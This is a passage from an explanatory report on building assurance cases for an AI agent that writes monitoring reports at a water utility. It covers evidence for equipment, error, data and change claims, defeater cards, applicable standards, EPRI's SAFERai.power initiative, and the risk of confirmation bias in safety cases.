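| Data: sensitive data stay within set bounds. | Broker logs, blocked connections, the supplier's contract, a list of recipients | Strong for what the agent can read, weaker for what people and suppliers do with it | A forwarded report, or a cloud supplier that keeps the data |
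| Change: the other claims remain true after changes. | Version records, repeated tests, switch-off drills, a list of changes with owners | Moderate, because it depends on people noticing changes | An unannounced model update, or a new sampling procedure that nobody connected with the agent |

#### The equipment claim

The claim that the agent cannot change equipment can rest on the system's architecture. Whatever the model writes, the agent has no tool that changes anything, and the firewall blocks connections into OT. A single failed write attempt is stronger evidence than a single correct report, because the firewall will block the next attempt too unless somebody changes the rule, whereas the model may answer differently next time.

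Doshi and colleagues make the same distinction between safeguards that make a failure less likely and constraints that rule it out. They modelled their calendar agent in Alloy, software that checks every possible sequence of steps up to a set length. Alloy quickly found a way for private data to leak when the agent had no constraints. After they added constraints, Alloy found no violations, and the agent could still reschedule meetings.

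Their result applies to a model of the software, so a mistake in the installed version could still cause a leak. The utility has the same problem if an engineer opens a port for a weekend repair and forgets to close it. Engineers should compare the live firewall rules with the approved ones every day.

#### The error claim

The error claim has to be based on measurements of the model and its readers together. The utility lacks some of this evidence because it plants errors only in work orders and the monthly summary, so nobody knows how often a supervisor would notice an error in the 06:00 report.

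The utility can measure how often supervisors miss critical errors by simulating their morning planning. Engineers plant a critical error in each of 40 old reports, mix them with correct ones, and ask supervisors to plan the day with the SCADA trends available. If the supervisors catch 30 of the 40 errors, they have missed 25%, but with so few cases the true miss rate could be as high as 41%.

The replay test gave an upper bound of 0.99% for reports with a critical error. Multiplying the two bounds gives the share of reports with an error that the supervisor misses:

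0.99% × 41% = 0.41%, or about 1.5 reports a year

The utility therefore cannot rule out one or two unnoticed critical errors a year. The real number may be far lower, since the replay test found no critical errors.

The multiplication also assumes that the agent's own errors are as easy to notice as the planted ones. Suppose 1% of reports contain a critical error. Half of these errors look odd, and readers miss only 5% of them. The other half look plausible, and readers miss 90%:

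(0.5% × 5%) + (0.5% × 90%) = 0.475% of reports

A better model then stops making the errors that look odd. Its error rate halves, but 0.45% of reports still contain an unnoticed error. If the utility combined the new error rate with the readers' results from the old model, it would calculate 0.24% and wrongly conclude that the report had become twice as safe. It should instead repeat the simulated mornings with the new model's mistakes, if testing has found enough of them.

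The SCADA alarm reduces the harm from errors about low pressure, but not from an undeclared data gap or a wrongly diagnosed bearing. Some risk will remain after all these measures. British safety law requires operators to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. The utility's operations manager has to accept the remaining risk by name, and should also ask how many errors supervisors miss with the fallback report, because the agent may still be the better choice.

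#### The data and change claims

The data claim needs both kinds of evidence. The broker prevents the agent from fetching unlisted tags, and engineers can test that. But the broker can't stop a planner from forwarding the report to a contractor, and it can't ensure that a cloud supplier keeps to its contract.

The change claim depends most on the organisation. Ampyx Cyber's warning about updates that escape a utility's change process applies here, but the change need not involve AI. If the laboratory stops taking samples at weekends, the error claim becomes weaker even if nobody has touched the agent. Every assumption in the case therefore needs an owner who will hear about such a change. For the sampling procedure, this should be the head of water quality, not an engineer on the agent's team.

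### Recording the counter-arguments

Gohar and colleagues reviewed 46 papers and identified 16 things that a record of a defeater should contain, such as who raised it, what it assumes and what risk remains. They propose a card that answers six questions. The utility's card for its sampling problem could look like this:

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What? | The night operator acknowledges the alarm and leaves the samples to the day shift. |
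| Who? | A shift supervisor raised it, and a control engineer confirmed that SCADA allows it. |
| When? | During the hazard analysis, before the limited release |
| Where? | All 40 stations, on night shifts |
| Why? | The alarm protects customers only if somebody orders samples. |
| How? | SCADA keeps the alarm open until the operator enters a sample request number. The operator could still enter a false number. Reopen this card if any alarm goes two hours without a request. |

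The utility should also keep a record of the defeaters it rejected and why. Otherwise the next engineer may raise the same objection, or fail to notice that the reason for rejecting it no longer holds. Gohar and colleagues tried their cards in only two case studies of their own and have not yet tested them with users, so it is unclear whether the cards improve decisions.

### What the methods and standards cover

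No single standard covers all four claims. CISA and ASD's ACSC noted in December 2025 that international technical standards for AI mostly suit IT, and that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards used in OT. The main options are as follows:

| Method or standard | Covers | Leaves out | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 62443 | Security of industrial control systems, including division into zones with controlled connections | Whether a report is true | A series whose parts have separate editions |
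| IEC 61508 | Electronic systems that perform safety functions, with four levels of required reliability | Advice that people may ignore | Second edition from 2010, with a third in preparation |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI in safety functions, and conventional protection around AI | Binding requirements | Technical report from 2024, with a more detailed specification, TS 22440, in preparation |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Baseline cyber security for AI models and systems | Correct calculations and plant hazards | European standard, version 2.1.1 |
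| DNV-RP-0671 | A framework for assuring systems that contain AI | Ready-made limits for a monitoring agent | Recommended practice from September 2023, listed as current |
| York's AMLAS | Machine-learning components | The people and procedures around them | Available for download |
| York's SACE | Autonomous systems in complex environments | Detailed assurance of the model | Available for download |
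| York's BIG argument | The whole system, including ethical questions | Test results for any particular agent | Preprint and guidance from 2025 |

Before naming an IEC or ISO document in a contract, the utility should check which edition is in force, because several are under revision.

IEC 62443 helps most with the equipment and data claims. IEC 61508 is useful mainly as a reason to keep the agent out of safety functions. Even at the standard's lowest safety level, a function in continuous use must average less than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. The utility could not show this for its agent by testing, but it can ask for such evidence from the maker of a pressure switch that stops a pump.

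The ETSI standard seems to have recently replaced TS 104 223, a technical specification with the same title. The December 2025 guidance lists the specification, while ASD's ACSC listed the European standard in May 2026. The standard was not written specifically for OT, but it could help the utility question a supplier about security.

DNV's *Assurance of AI-enabled systems* (2023), the practice in the table, predates most language-model agents, but its general approach still applies. Hafver (2025), in a presentation for DNV, matches each difficulty with a remedy, such as frequent updating for systems that change and modular assurance where several organisations share responsibility. DNV (2026) also argues that a one-time assessment is not enough for systems with AI. DNV sells assurance and so benefits from repeat assessments, but the utility's experience with updates and renamed tags supports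 the advice.

The University of York's BIG argument ("balanced, integrated and grounded") combines AMLAS and SACE with a method for ethical arguments. AMLAS suits a utility that trains its own model to detect faults, but a utility that buys a language model usually cannot document how the supplier trained it. The BIG argument is a better starting point for the monitoring agent because it covers the whole system.

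### SAFERai.power

Power companies may eventually have a more specific method. In August 2026 EPRI launched SAFERai.power, an initiative with more than 25 founding members, including Duke Energy, Pacific Gas & Electric, Microsoft, NVIDIA and NERC. EPRI says it will produce a risk framework, templates for evidence packages and an open-source assessment tool (EPRI, 2026).

The central document will be an "AI System Risk File" covering a system's purpose, data sources, limitations, human oversight, test results, monitoring, incidents and the events that should trigger a new assessment. EPRI plans to have separate evidence from the provider, which knows the product, and from the deployer, which knows the local permissions, training and procedures. This would help the utility, because a provider cannot show that supervisors read the agent's reports carefully.

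None of this seems to be available yet. A search found only coverage of the launch, with no released framework or evidence package. This fits the roadmap, which schedules version 1.0 for months 13 to 18 and the full toolkit for 2028. If the first month was August 2026, version 1.0 would be due between August 2027 and January 2028.

Members pay $15,000 to $40,000 a year, depending on their size, and contribute about 80 hours of expert time. Suppliers will therefore help write the framework that utilities may later use to judge their products. EPRI says that paying higher fees gives members no commercial advantage in the framework's design, but outsiders can't judge how demanding the framework is until it is published. In the meantime, a water utility could use the published headings of the risk file as a checklist.

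### Paperwork and confirmation bias

People who write an assurance case usually want the system approved, so they may look for evidence in its favour and stop when the document looks complete. This contributed to the deaths of all 14 people on board a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006. In 2009, an official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people involved had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

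Critics have raised similar objections to safety cases for advanced AI, and Feakins and colleagues discuss two of them. Greenblatt argues that such cases harm people's thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Bowen and colleagues worry that developers may stop testing once they have one compelling case.

Feakins and colleagues reply that these objections apply to badly made cases, which safety engineers call "paper safety". A proper case begins during design, collects evidence about risks and continues until the system is retired. They also report that three quarters of British military aircraft had a case in a common graphical notation in 2014. That doesn't show that the cases prevented accidents, and the Nimrod also had a safety case. The utility should therefore build the remedies into its own case.

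Explicit defeaters are one remedy, provided someone has an incentive to find them. The utility could ask each person who signs the case to add at least one new defeater. Another proposal is to make the argument that the system is dangerous in a separate "risk case". Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence have reviewed and rejected this method. A single document with serious defeaters is also easier to keep up to date than two opposing ones.

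Independent assessors can also review the assurance case. ASD's ACSC recommends regular third-party reviews of systems with privileged access. The assessor should report to the board rather than the agent's owner, choose which nights to replay, and have access to the raw logs and rejected defeaters. The assessor's fee must not depend on approval. A small utility could exchange engineers with a neighbouring one for a few days, although colleagues who review each other every year may become reluctant to criticise each other's work.

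Live indicators help to keep the case from going out of date:

| Claim | Indicator | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Every firewall rule matches the approved list | Disconnect the agent until engineers explain the difference |
| Errors | Every low-pressure alarm leads to a sample request within two hours | Send the fallback pressure figures until the procedure works |
| Data | Every recipient of the report is on the list | Stop delivery to the unlisted address |
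| Change | The running versions match those in the case | Use the fallback report until the tests are complete |

An indicator can also be falsely reassuring. For example, sample requests may all arrive on time because operators have learned to enter a number and close the alarm. The assessor should therefore check a few requests against the laboratory's results.

### Scaling the effort

A full case for every AI-written report would waste time and encourage the paperwork that critics complain about. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, include proportionality to risk among the established principles of safety assurance. The utility could use three levels:

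| Use | Case | Assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly energy summary for the office | One page | A colleague outside the team |
| Draft pump inspections | Hazard table, the four claims in brief, main defeaters | An engineer from another department |
| Morning report and monthly summary | Full case with live indicators | Someone outside the utility |

One page is enough if a mistake could cost only a little time or money, nobody uses the report to run or maintain equipment, it does not go to a regulator, and it contains no sensitive data. For the weekly energy summary, the page could read:

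| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What is it for? | It shows the energy manager which offices and depots used more electricity than last year. |
| Why use an agent? | A script calculates the totals, and the agent looks for explanations in building records. |
| What is the worst likely mistake? | The manager asks an electrician to inspect a healthy heating system. |
| What can it read and change? | It reads office and depot meters and building records, and changes nothing. |
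| How do we know it works? | Software checks the totals against the electricity bill, and the manager compared ten old summaries with the records. |
| What could prove us wrong? | Someone may start using the summary to set the pumping budget. |
| What happens if it fails? | The manager uses the script's totals. |
| Who is responsible? | The energy manager, who reviews this page every year |
| When is one page no longer enough? | When the summary includes pumping stations, goes to a regulator or feeds another program |

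CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to consider established tools before AI, so even the shortest form should include the question of why the utility needs an agent. If nobody can answer it, the utility should use the script instead, and it won't need the assurance case.
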